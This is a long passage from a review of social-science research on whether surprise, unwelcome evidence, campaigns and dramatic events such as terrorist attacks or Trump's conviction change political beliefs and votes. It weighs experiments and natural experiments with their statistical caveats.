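Redlawsk and colleagues suspected that a little anxiety is not enough to make people judge a candidate more accurately. People who like a candidate might explain away a few unwelcome facts and even come to like the candidate more, as Redlawsk (2002) had found. With enough unwelcome facts, their anxiety would rise and their judgments would become more accurate.

To test this, they ran a mock presidential primary with 207 people from eastern Iowa and analysed the results for 189 of them. Participants had 25 minutes to read about four fictional candidates from their own party by clicking on headlines that came and went on a screen. After about seven minutes they rated each candidate from 0 to 100. The computer then randomly assigned each person to a 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% chance that new information about their favourite would be unwelcome. A supporter of abortion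 rights, for example, might learn that the candidate opposed abortion.

Participants chose what to read, so the share of unwelcome facts they met differed from the share the computer had assigned. The researchers used the random assignment to predict each person's actual share, and then fitted a curve relating that share to the change in their rating of the favourite:

change in rating = 1.207I − 0.055I² + 0.0005I³ + other terms,

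where I is the percentage of unwelcome information. The other terms allow for the first rating and for how much the person read. The curve peaks where its slope, 1.207 − 0.110I + 0.0015I², is zero, which is at 13.4%. This is the tipping point. Beyond it ratings fall, but Redlawsk and colleagues calculate that they stay above the level for a candidate with no unwelcome facts until about 28%. (The rounded coefficients above give 30%.)

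The fall in support is the more certain half of the result. Ratings dropped in the groups assigned to 40% and 80%, and the change in these groups differed significantly from that in the other three. Fewer than 20% of the people who saw the most unwelcome facts voted for their original favourite. Written information alone had changed most of their choices in under 20 minutes, though they were choosing among invented politicians they had only just learned about.

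The initial rise is much less certain. The groups assigned to 0%, 10% and 20% did not differ significantly, and the term that produces the rise, 1.207I, has a p-value of 0.092, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Because few people agree with a candidate on everything, even the group assigned to 0% encountered 15.5% unwelcome facts on average. The randomised groups therefore provide little information about what happens below 13.4%.

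The curve also starts to rise again when about 60% of the facts are unwelcome, and it implies that people would rate a candidate with only unwelcome facts above one with none. Redlawsk and colleagues think ratings level off because people stop reading about the old favourite and turn to someone else. That is plausible, but a curve this wrong at high percentages is a poor guide to exactly where the threshold is at low ones, and the researchers themselves put little weight on the exact figure.

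The evidence that anxiety caused the turn is weaker still. Participants rated their mood before the campaign and after voting. Negative feelings rose with the share of unwelcome facts but were somewhat lower again in the group that saw the most, as the theory would predict. But the rise was less than half a point on a five-point scale, and the researchers didn't measure mood when people gave up on their candidate. They also tried to create anxiety directly by telling about half the participants that future funding depended on their performance, but this didn't make them anxious enough to be useful. The experiment therefore varied only the information directly, and emotion changed with it.

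### Good news and bad news

Research by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues suggests that bad news changes beliefs less than good news does, although people who think shocks change minds usually have disasters in mind. In their standard task, people estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or serious illness. They then see how common each event is and estimate their own chance again. On average, they revise their estimates more when an event turns out to be less likely than they thought than when it turns out to be more likely.

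*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) argued that the method can produce this pattern in people with no bias at all, and reported five experiments that found no evidence of a bias. For example, suppose two careful drivers each know things about themselves that halve their odds of an accident compared with the average driver. One thinks the average risk is 40%, the other thinks it is 20%, and both learn that it is 30%. By Bayes' rule, the first should lower their estimate of their own risk from 25% to 17.6%, a change of 7.4 points, and the second should raise theirs from 11.1% to 17.6%, a change of 6.5 points. Both were wrong about the average risk by the same amount and both updated correctly, but the good news had the larger effect. For reckless drivers with double the average odds, the bad news would have the larger effect, at 12.8 points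 against 11.0.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that real participants don't resemble the careful drivers. In data from 32 people, the average likelihood ratio, which compares people's own odds with everyone else's, was 1.12, not clearly different from 1, and in another laboratory's data it was 1.55. Ratios like these should produce either no bias or the opposite bias. The 32 participants also departed further from Bayes' rule after bad news than after good news. The average gap was about 0.45 standard deviations of the within-person differences.

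Shah and colleagues also objected to how the standard task separates good news from bad. Suppose someone thinks their own risk of robbery is 10% and the average risk is 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. In the standard task, this counts as bad news because 30% is above 10%, even though the average is lower than the person expected. Garrett and Sharot point to two earlier studies that asked people to estimate both their own risk and the average risk, used both estimates to classify the news, and still found the bias.

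They also explain why Shah and colleagues found the reverse pattern for pleasant events. Most of the events on the list were uncommon, so people's first guesses could be too high by more than they could be too low. When simulated people moved their guesses a random distance towards the truth, a false bias appeared in all 1,000 runs with such a list, but in only 5% of runs with a balanced one. Garrett and Sharot then ran a new experiment with a balanced list of everyday events and found that people updated more on good news than on bad, for both pleasant and unpleasant events.

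The reply answers the main objections, but it comes from the laboratory that reported the disputed finding. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* argues that there is still reason to doubt much of the evidence for optimism. Its own analysis finds widespread conservatism, meaning that people revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires.

Whether political news is good or bad depends on the audience, so a scandal that dismays one party's voters may please the other's. *The Heart Trumps the Head* tracked people's confidence about who would win the 2016 US presidential election as they saw new evidence, and reported a bias towards the result they wanted.

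### Cause, sign or route to attention

Surprise might accompany a change of mind without contributing to it. Bayesian surprise is the size of a change in belief, so if the feeling of surprise follows that quantity, the people whose beliefs change most will feel most surprised, even if the feeling has no effect on their beliefs. *Seeing the error in my “Bayes”* (Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues, 2023) found that children's pupil responses after making predictions correlated with a calculated degree of belief change. One would expect such a correlation if surprise accompanied belief change without contributing to it.

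The tone experiment is better evidence that surprise has an effect, by directing people's attention to the correct answer. Redlawsk and colleagues found a similar effect on reading. Participants spent about 0.6 seconds longer on unwelcome facts about their favourite candidate than on welcome ones, after allowing for length and reading speed. But the extra time did not always make their judgements more accurate, since people can use it to think of objections.

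Attention also helps only if people have something informative to attend to. In the laboratory, the experimenter gives the correct answer right after the surprise, but after a real shock people choose their own sources. Sellers, Ferron and Chiew (2021), in *Prediction Error, Emotion, and Information-Seeking Behaviors*, surveyed people twice around the 2020 US presidential election. The gap between the result and what people had expected and wanted predicted both their emotional reactions and changes in how partisan their media choices were.

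Holbrook's advert experiment comes closest to showing that emotion affects opinion other than through attention. Viewers who became anxious responded more to new information but remembered it less accurately, though closer attention should have improved their memory. However, this is a single result, and the viewers who became anxious may have differed in other ways from those who did not.

### Convictions and identity

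Participants in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds. *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) notes that research on hypercorrection has mostly used trivia questions. People's friendships don't depend on their answers to questions such as which rock makes up Devils Tower. Redlawsk and colleagues chose a primary election so that party loyalty would not affect the results. They expect strong partisans in a general election to need far more unwelcome information before they change their minds.

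Confidence may also work differently for convictions. *Updating false beliefs* (2022) proposes that people update less when they have *misplaced certainty*, meaning that they feel certain about something they recognise as uncertain. Such people already accept that the evidence is incomplete, so further evidence may not surprise them much.

Personality may also affect how readily people change their minds. Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues found that people who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a tendency to value obedience and convention, updated their beliefs less after learning they were wrong. In PsyPost's *Right-wing authoritarians are less likely to update false beliefs after corrective feedback*, Sinclair notes that the statements used in the study avoided strongly political beliefs and that participants learned only whether each one was true or false. She thinks feedback that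 gives reasons might work better.

When experimenters test political facts, people often accept corrections that hurt their own side. In *Processing political misinformation*, belief in false claims by Donald Trump fell substantially among both Democrats and Republicans immediately after they read explanations. *Would I lie to you?* found the same in Britain for claims by politicians whom participants supported. But these are beliefs about particular statements, and a voter can accept that many of a politician's claims are false without changing their attitude to the politician.

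*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports a survey experiment in which hostility between the parties made partisans more resistant to evidence. Many events that might shock people into changing their minds, such as a political killing or a disputed election, also increase that hostility.

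## Controlled trials of persuasion by people and campaigns

If people resisted evidence strongly enough, a good argument against a view could leave them more convinced of it. During the 2010s, many people believed that correcting a political falsehood normally had this effect, and this became one of the best-known reasons for thinking arguments are useless.

### The backfire effect

The idea comes mainly from experiments in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005, 130 students at a university in the American Midwest read a mock news report of a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. For a randomly chosen group, the report added that an official investigation had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction and no active programme to make them. The students then rated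 how far they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion and had hidden or destroyed them.

Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Nyhan and Reifler called the conservatives' reaction a *backfire effect*. They suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact in their heads may end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with.

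The study included only 33 conservatives, so the rise from 32% to 64% amounts to about four or five people. When the researchers ran a revised version a few months later, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler thought conservatives might have followed the Bush administration, which had moved on to other reasons for the war. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) reports backfire in two of their five experiments and criticizes journalists and other researchers for treating it as a general law.

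In a much larger study, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. An early draft covered 36 issues and reported one backfire, again about Iraq's weapons, but a simpler wording of that correction did not backfire (Poynter, 2016). According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

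Other teams also failed to reproduce the effect. Swire-Thompson (2022) points out that it had appeared only in subgroups, which differed from study to study. We would expect this pattern from chance, since a researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group that moved in the wrong direction.

Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare. He says most researchers agree that corrections make beliefs modestly more accurate, but that the improvement often fades. In April 2011, for example, Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to disprove the rumour that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Political evidence is rarely so conclusive, and this evidence arrived as a major news event, so the effects of events can fade as well as those of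 arguments.

Nyhan blames people's return to false beliefs partly on politicians and media outlets that keep repeating the claims, and partly on corrections not reaching the people who saw them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Even a successful correction may not change attitudes, because people can accept a fact and then blame whichever party they already disliked for it.

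### Persuasion in parallel

The most systematic evidence on attitudes to policies comes from the 23 survey experiments collected in Coppock's book. A typical opinion article, video advertisement or summary of a scientific finding shifted people's attitudes by about 5 percentage points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Between a third and a half of the shift remained ten days later. In the one study that followed people for 30 days, the effect shrank somewhat by day 10 and then held steady.

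In one of the experiments, a randomly chosen group read a 1,000-word article from the *Wall Street Journal* in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed replacing the tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%. Coppock and his collaborators tested the article on 860 people recruited online and 518 policy professionals, such as journalists, lawyers and political staff in Washington. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the article raised support for a flat tax by about 19 points among online Republicans and 9 among online Democrats. Among the professionals, it raised support by about 9 points for Republicans and 5 for Democrats, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance. After ten days, the online Republicans had kept 80% of their shift and the online Democrats 58%, while the professionals had kept less than half of theirs.

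Everyone moved towards Paul's position, which is what Coppock means by *persuasion in parallel*. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the Democrats, so the article widened the gap between the parties. Coppock considers such differences too small to matter politically. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues (2023), *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist John Sides asks whether movement should count as parallel when one party moves two or three times as far as the other. The weaker claim that groups do not move in opposite directions has better support, since none of Coppock's experiments found a backlash.

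The 1979 death-penalty study, in which both sides seemed to become more sure of their views, asked participants to judge how their own views had changed. Guess and Coppock repeated the study with randomly assigned evidence and asked participants directly about the death penalty. People on both sides moved in the direction of the evidence they read.

Coppock deliberately leaves out *group cues*, which are messages about who supports what. Telling people that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Several critics reply that most real political messages contain such cues, and that experimenters make people read things they would otherwise skip. Outside an experiment, Republicans and Democrats choose different sources, and two groups that respond in the same way to different information will drift apart. This makes growing polarisation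 in the polls compatible with Coppock's results, but it also limits what we can infer from them about ordinary politics.

### Campaign contact and votes

Votes are much harder to change than opinions about tax. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, run with a national canvassing organisation. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months of a general election, mostly by post, phone or home visit, shifted the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one voter in 800, and the true effect could easily be zero. The nine new experiments, which measured face-to-face canvassing much more precisely, found an average effect of zero.

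Unlike studies of televised debates, these trials can isolate the effect of one side's persuasion, because the opposing campaign does not know which voters are in the experiment and cannot aim its replies at them. But the trials measure the effect of one more contact on people who have already heard about the candidates for months. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have taken in all the information they want to retain, and that party loyalty determines most of what they have not yet decided.

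Several of their results fit this explanation. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the effect immediately, the average was 2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.5). In trials where researchers measured the effect of such early contact later, the average was −0.6 points (−2.5 to 1.4). In votes on ballot measures, where no party label appears beside the options, the average effect was 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but less certain (−1.4 to 10.4).

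Campaigns occasionally do better in general elections by finding out who is persuadable. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, the organisation they worked with, ran early experiments to find responsive groups and then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. Such experiments are expensive, and in some elections they find no persuadable group.

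### Political advertisements

Average effects could be small because most messages are mediocre, in which case the right advertisement at the right moment would do much better. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested this in *The small effects of political advertising are small*. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential election, they showed 49 real advertisements to random subsets of 34,000 Americans, while a control group watched a car insurance advertisement.

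On average, an advertisement moved people's rating of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. Its effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. Effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground and other states.

The researchers estimate that the advertisements' true effects on candidate ratings varied a little, with a standard deviation of 0.07 scale points. If that is right, an advertisement two standard deviations better than average would move ratings by only about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The largest positive estimate in any week was 0.43 scale points, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which corrects a higher figure in the original article. With 59 experiments of modest size,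 a few estimates that large will arise by chance.

This matters for the surprise claim because advertisers try hard to provoke emotion. In The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*, Vavreck says there are no "game-changers". The magazine summarizes the research as showing that the number of advertisements matters more than their artistry, and that effects are larger in less prominent races, such as House races. Online advertising seems to follow the same pattern. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran digital advertisements in randomly chosen areas, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and found little effect on the Democratic vote share.

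### Deep canvassing

The most encouraging trials for would-be persuaders tested *deep canvassing*, in which the canvasser asks what a voter thinks, listens without judging, and swaps personal stories with them. The Los Angeles LGBT Center developed the method, but the first prominent study of its canvassing turned out to be unreliable. The journal *Science* retracted the study in 2015 after one of its two authors said that he had destroyed the original data, according to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*.

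Broockman and Kalla (2016, *Durably reducing transphobia*) then carried out a genuine trial with the same organisation and a local partner in Miami. They invited 68,378 registered voters to take an online survey, and 1,825 did. Canvassers visited their homes to talk about transgender people or, for a randomly chosen half, about recycling. The analysis compares the two groups among the 501 people who came to the door, so differences in who answered should not distort the result.

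In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to consider whether that experience helped them understand what transgender people face. Afterwards, voters rated their feelings towards transgender people about 10 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 than the recycling group did. By comparison, Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians rose 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Both Democrats and Republicans were still more accepting three months later.

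The effect on support for a law against discrimination is less certain. The first two follow-up surveys found none. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they registered a plan to define it in the question and did so from six weeks on. Support was then 0.36 points higher in the canvassed group on a seven-point scale, or 6 points out of 100. The gap was 0.40 points just after everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and 0.30 points at three months, though these last two results are statistically significant only on a lenient one-sided test. The advertisement lowered support in both groups, but that effect was gone by three months.

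*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three further experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places. The first comes closest to a direct test of Stein Lubrano's view that arguments alone achieve nothing. Some canvassers gave voters arguments about unauthorised immigrants, while others had the same conversation but also exchanged stories without passing judgement. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. The conversations that included stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes towards transgender people, found effects of 0.08 standard deviations in one and 0.04 in the other, which was carried out by phone.

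These effects are much smaller than the one in Miami. A standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 100 can't exceed 50, so Miami's 10-point shift was at least 0.2 standard deviations. Even an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is hard to detect, so arguments alone may have had a smaller effect that the trial missed.

The stories only partly fit the surprise claim. They made the conversation more personal and probably more emotional, but nothing dramatic happened to anyone, and the voters supplied many of the stories from their own lives. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tried to separate the effects of different narrative strategies and found support for *perspective-getting*, which means hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group.

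### A month of CNN

Broockman and Kalla have also tested much longer exposure than a 30-second advertisement or a ten-minute doorstep conversation. In September 2020 they offered a random subset of regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. By the end of the month, these viewers differed from the others in their beliefs about current events and in which issues they thought important. For example, they were more likely to know that Covid-19 can cause lasting illness, and less likely to think that violent protests deserved more of the president's attention than the virus.

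Broockman and Kalla trace part of the effect to what each channel leaves out. Someone who watches only one channel can reason well and still reach a slanted view, because the channel has already selected the facts they hear. When the payments stopped, most participants went back to Fox, and within about two months most of the differences had faded. The experiment shows that committed partisans can change their beliefs and priorities a few weeks before a presidential election. They are also hard to reach, since they had to be paid to watch another channel.

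### Video and text

If vividness were essential to persuasion, people would respond much more to a video than to a written account of the same thing. Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 7,000 Americans in two survey experiments, one mainly on political advertisements and the other on videos about Covid-19. Each participant watched a clip, read a detailed transcript of it, or saw neither.

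People who watched the video were clearly more likely to believe that the events in it had happened, but its advantage in changing their attitudes and intentions was much smaller. The idea that text is too dull to persuade therefore adds little support to the ceiling claim. The results support the staging claim more strongly, because someone who fakes an event needs people to believe it happened, and belief is where video had its clearest advantage.

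The clips were mostly ordinary political material, so the result may not apply to footage of a massacre or a riot. Participants also had to read or watch whatever the researchers gave them. On a phone, people can scroll past a page of text in a second, so video may reach many more of them than text does. These experiments did not measure that difference.

### Concessions and facts on Reddit

The r/ChangeMyView study by Freeborn and colleagues seems to support the view that how someone argues matters more than the evidence they offer. In their statistical model, replies that conceded a point had about 2.4 times the odds of earning a *delta*, the forum's badge for changing a poster's view, and replies that showed empathy about 1.5 times. Replies labelled as using logic and evidence had about 15% lower odds, and those that challenged the poster's arguments about 31% lower. These multipliers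 are rough, because each strategy's effect in the model also depends on how likely the poster already seemed to change their mind.

Differences in what the studies compare partly explain why the randomised trials found that information persuades people, while r/ChangeMyView shows an apparent penalty for evidence. In a survey experiment, the control group gets no argument. On r/ChangeMyView, almost every reply contains one, and the most common label is logic and evidence, so the study compares one style of argument with another. A successful reply that concedes a point and then presents a strong fact counts as a success for concession, even if it was the fact that persuaded the reader.

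The outcomes also differ. A delta is a public admission of a changed mind, and someone who had moved 5 points towards the other side might not think that worth announcing. They may also find it easier to admit to someone gracious. The strategies were also not randomly assigned. People may save their statistics for the most stubborn posters, which would make evidence look ineffective even if it worked well.

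Even so, the Reddit result agrees with that of the immigration experiment, which used random assignment and found that showing respect for the other person helps. Neither study implies that an argument's content doesn't matter.

### Small effects and no effect

On a common scale, the trials look like this. The figures for votes assume an evenly divided electorate.

| Message | Outcome | Average shift | Standard deviations |
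|---|---|---|---|
| Typical article, video or research summary (Coppock) | Attitude to a policy | About 5 points | 0.1 |
| Doorstep arguments with stories (Kalla and Broockman) | Attitudes about unauthorised immigrants | – | 0.08 |
| Doorstep arguments alone (Kalla and Broockman) | Attitudes about unauthorised immigrants | None detected | – |
| Contact about a ballot measure (Kalla and Broockman) | Vote | 3.2 points | 0.06 |
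| One presidential advertisement (Coppock and colleagues) | Intended vote | 0.7 points, not significant | 0.01 |
| Contact late in a general election (Kalla and Broockman) | Vote | 0.13 points, not significant | 0.003 |

Arguments can change factual beliefs and attitudes to most policies, but they have almost no effect on votes in the last weeks of a general election. The campaign trials test this hardest case, so they don't show that people ignore arguments in general. A voter choosing between a Democrat and a Republican in October has a party loyalty and months of news coverage to go on, but may never have thought about a policy such as a flat tax.

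Even in the hardest case, the effect may not be exactly zero. If the average of 0.13 points is right, a campaign that reaches a million voters gains about 1,300 votes, which could decide a very close race. At the top of the confidence interval, it would gain 5,500.

The trials give the ceiling claim some support, because professional advertisers with large budgets produced 49 messages and none was clearly much more persuasive than the others. But nearly all of these experiments tested a single short message or conversation. In the CNN experiment, people heard a different selection of facts for hours every week, and their beliefs changed, though a single advertisement would barely have affected them.

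## Natural experiments: what real events do to opinion and policy

On 10 September 2001, 51% of Americans approved of President George W. Bush. Within two weeks of the next day's terrorist attacks, his approval had risen to 90%, the highest any American president had reached, according to *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* by Nägel, Nivette and Czymara. On a yes-or-no question, a rise of 39 percentage points is nearly 0.8 standard deviations, about eight times the effect of the typical article or video in Coppock's experiments. Political scientists call such a surge in support for leaders a *rally-round-the-flag effect*.

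People remember 11 September 2001 because it was exceptional, so its effect on opinion is not enough to support the surprise claim. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure the effects of more ordinary disasters, attacks and scandals.

### Surveys that an event interrupts

A large opinion survey takes weeks or months to complete. If something dramatic happens during that time, some people will have answered before it and others after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández explain in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* how to use this split as a substitute for random assignment. The estimated effect is the average answer after the event minus the average answer before it.

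The comparison depends on two main conditions. The date of a person's interview must be unrelated to the answer they would have given without the event, and the event must be the only thing that makes the later answers different.

The first condition often fails because some people are harder to reach than others, so the people interviewed before an event can differ from those interviewed after it. Retired people are often at home when the interviewer calls, while people with jobs may need several visits. Muñoz and colleagues found that in 18 of 21 countries in the 2014 round of the European Social Survey, people who took more attempts to contact were interviewed later. Suppose retired people rate their trust in the government at 5 out of 10 and everyone else rates it at 4. If retired people make up 60% of the sample before a bombing and 40% after it, average trust will fall from 4.6 to 4.4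 even if the bombing changed nobody's mind. Researchers can correct for this by comparing people of similar age, employment and region. They can also test whether a false "effect" appears on a date when nothing happened.

The second condition fails if something else happens at the same time. The 2016 attack in Nice took place during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a surge of national feeling afterwards might have come from either one. Timing can also be deliberate, as when a newspaper holds back a scandal until it will do the most damage.

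A harder problem is what Muñoz and colleagues call *collateral events*, the reactions that an event sets off. After an attack, the government makes a statement, the opposition supports or criticises it, and journalists choose what to emphasise. The survey measures the combined effect of the attack and these reactions, so the method cannot easily separate the effect of an event from that of the arguments about it.

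Expectations cause another difficulty. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, point out that few events are completely unexpected. The date of a verdict or a summit may be public while its outcome is not, and people may adjust their views in advance. If their earlier opinion is an average of what they would think in each outcome, weighted by how likely they consider it, then

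visible change = (1 − p) × full effect,

where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a conviction would cost a politician 10 points of support compared with an acquittal, and voters already thought a conviction 60% likely. Only 4 points of the loss will appear when the verdict arrives.

Interviewing the same people before and after an event keeps differences in who responds from being mistaken for changes in opinion, but it can distort the answers. Bertoli and colleagues note that respondents may repeat their first answers, which hides real changes. Respondents may also answer less honestly in the second interview, since violent events can make people more anxious to give a socially acceptable reply.

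### Terrorism and political attitudes

Researchers have studied terrorism with these methods more than any other kind of shock. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* combined 1,733 estimates from 326 studies, covering more than 400,000 people between 1985 and 2020. On average, terrorism had a correlation of 0.126 with hostility to outgroups such as Muslims and immigrants, 0.131 with conservative attitudes and 0.090 with rallying to the nation and its leaders. By the usual conversion, these are about 0.25, 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations. In Godefroidt's example, an effect of average size would move someone who feels neutral about illegal immigrants from 50 to about 43 on a scale from 0 to 100.

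These averages probably overstate the effect of attacks. Nearly half of the studies asked people about their feelings on terrorism and their political views at the same time. People who already dislike Muslims may worry more about Islamist attacks as a result, which would produce the same correlation as worry causing dislike. Studies that are better at separating cause from effect find smaller effects, as the figures for hostility to outgroups show.

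| Type of study | Correlation with hostility | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.126 | 0.25 |
| Correlational | 0.167 | 0.34 |
| Randomised experiments | 0.090 | 0.18 |
| Natural experiments and long-term surveys | 0.089 | 0.18 |
| At least a day between exposure and answer | 0.062 | 0.12 |

An effect of 0.18 standard deviations is larger than the 0.1 Coppock found for a typical message. But his participants spent a few minutes on one article or video, whereas people hear about little else for days after a major attack. Broockman and Kalla paid people to watch CNN for a month, which is closer to that level of exposure, and this also changed the viewers' beliefs and priorities for a while.

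People's reactions also depend on who carried out an attack. The average correlation between terrorism and hostility to outgroups was 0.121 in studies of Islamist terrorism but 0.056, not clearly different from zero, in studies of other kinds. Hostility was greatest towards groups that people associate with the attackers. Godefroidt suggests that people may be reacting less to violence itself than to violence by particular groups, which politicians and journalists are also more likely to label "terrorism". The evidence for this is limited, since only 2% of the estimates concern the far right. If this is correct, attacks that kill the same number of people will change opinion differently depending on the story people hear about them.

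The rally after 11 September is a poor guide to other attacks. Studies of that attack found an average correlation of 0.224 between the attack and rallying, or 0.46 standard deviations, while studies of other attacks found 0.061, or 0.12 standard deviations. Nägel and colleagues examined eight deadly jihadist attacks that happened while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in the country attacked. Trust in parliament rose by an average of 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be due to chance, and trust in the police did not rise.

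Trust rose most clearly after the January 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris, which set off the "Je suis Charlie" movement. It fell after the Moscow airport bombing of 2011. It hardly changed after a lorry driver attacked a Christmas market in Berlin in 2016, although that attack was just as shocking and received heavy coverage. A rally seems to need something besides a shock, such as leaders people are ready to trust or a movement they can join.

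### Repeated attacks and fading effects

If surprise gives an attack its force, repeated attacks should have less and less effect, but 724 estimates of how Islamist terrorism affects opinion in Western democracies show little sign of this. The number of earlier attacks in a country makes little difference to the effect. The average effect did shrink by about 0.01 standard deviations a year after 2001, but the trend disappears after adjusting for the country, the number of deaths and the type of study. The United States, where effects are larger, accounts for 63% of the studies from before 2005 and 22% of later ones.

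Two attacks at London Bridge happened during general election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that compared their views with those of the parties. In June 2017, two weeks after the Manchester Arena bombing, three men killed eight people there. In November 2019 a man killed two people in the same area. People who used the website in the three days after the 2017 attack favoured tougher security policies by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations more than those who used it just before. In 2019 the difference was 0.12 to 0.13. Views on immigration also hardened, by about 0.1 standard deviations in 2017 and slightly less in 2019.

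The questions on security and immigration changed a little between the two elections, so the small decline may not be real. Website users are also younger and more interested in politics than most voters. Even so, Britons had lived through several attacks by 2019 and reacted about as strongly as before. This counts somewhat against a simple version of the surprise claim, though each attack was still rare enough to be a shock.

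The London effects were about the same size two weeks later and were still visible on polling day, when the website stopped collecting answers. Turkoglu and Chadefaux (2022), in *The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration*, followed the effects of many more attacks, using surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017. Terrorists choose their targets and dates, so places with attacks differ from places without them. To get round this, the researchers compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed, for instance because a bomb did not explode:

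effect = (after − before, successful attacks) − (after − before, failed attacks).

Internet searches about terrorism spiked after successful attacks but did not rise after failed ones. On the day after a successful attack, people rated their satisfaction with life about 0.25 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, more than half the drop that goes with being unemployed. The difference was no longer detectable after 11 days.

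Turkoglu and Chadefaux found that people felt worse about their lives for 11 days, but that their satisfaction with the government and attitudes to migrants didn't change, even in the first days. The contrast with London probably reflects which attacks each study includes. Researchers who study single cases tend to pick famous ones, whereas the European data cover every attack on a worldwide list, including many that few people remember.

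### Donald Trump's conviction

On 30 May 2024 a New York jury found Donald Trump guilty of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. The verdict is an unusually good test of whether a dramatic event changes votes, because it came while the polling company YouGov was re-interviewing a panel of about 6,000 Americans. Of the people in that round, 38% answered before the verdict and 62% after it.

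Among people who had supported Trump a month earlier, those who answered after the verdict were 1.5 percentage points *more* likely to say they would still vote for him than those who answered before it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Adjusting for respondents' characteristics, or for who tends to answer surveys late, did not change the result.

Yet when the same people were asked directly after the verdict, about 60% of Trump's earlier supporters said it had made them much more likely to vote for him. Nearly all of them had already planned to vote for him, so they were probably expressing loyalty rather than reporting a change.

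Asking people to predict their reaction worked little better. Before the verdict, about 10% of Trump's supporters said they would vote for him if the jury acquitted him but not if it convicted him. These supporters were lukewarm from the start, and only about two-thirds of them still planned to vote for him in the interviews just before the verdict. If they had meant what they said, his support in this group should have collapsed after the conviction on 30 May, but it did not fall detectably further.

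The verdict had no detectable effect even on Trump supporters who had said they didn't expect a conviction, which suggests that the lack of effect wasn't just due to voters adjusting in advance. These supporters may have learned little from the verdict because the press had reported the evidence throughout the trial. They may also have seen the prosecution as political, in which case, under Gershman's formula, their opinion of Trump would barely change.

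The polling that Stein Lubrano cites is consistent with this. Republicans' answers about felons in general changed a lot, but their choice of candidate barely changed.

Within weeks of the verdict, people gave wrong answers about how it had affected them, which supports Dutilh Novaes's warning against taking life histories at face value.

### Recessions in early adulthood

Some events affect beliefs for decades, mainly among people who live through them when young. *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2024) reviews research on aggregate shocks, which are recessions, wars and other events that affect a whole society. Much of this research supports the *impressionable-years hypothesis*, the idea that people form their basic political outlook between about 18 and 25 and change it much less afterwards.

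Comparing generations is weak evidence of a recession's effect, because people born in the same year share many other experiences. Giuliano and Spilimbergo therefore compared Americans of the same age who grew up in different regions, only some of which had severe recessions. People whose region had one during their formative years were more likely to vote for right-leaning parties later in life and less likely to support government redistribution. The effect on political preferences was about 50% larger than that of being unemployed.

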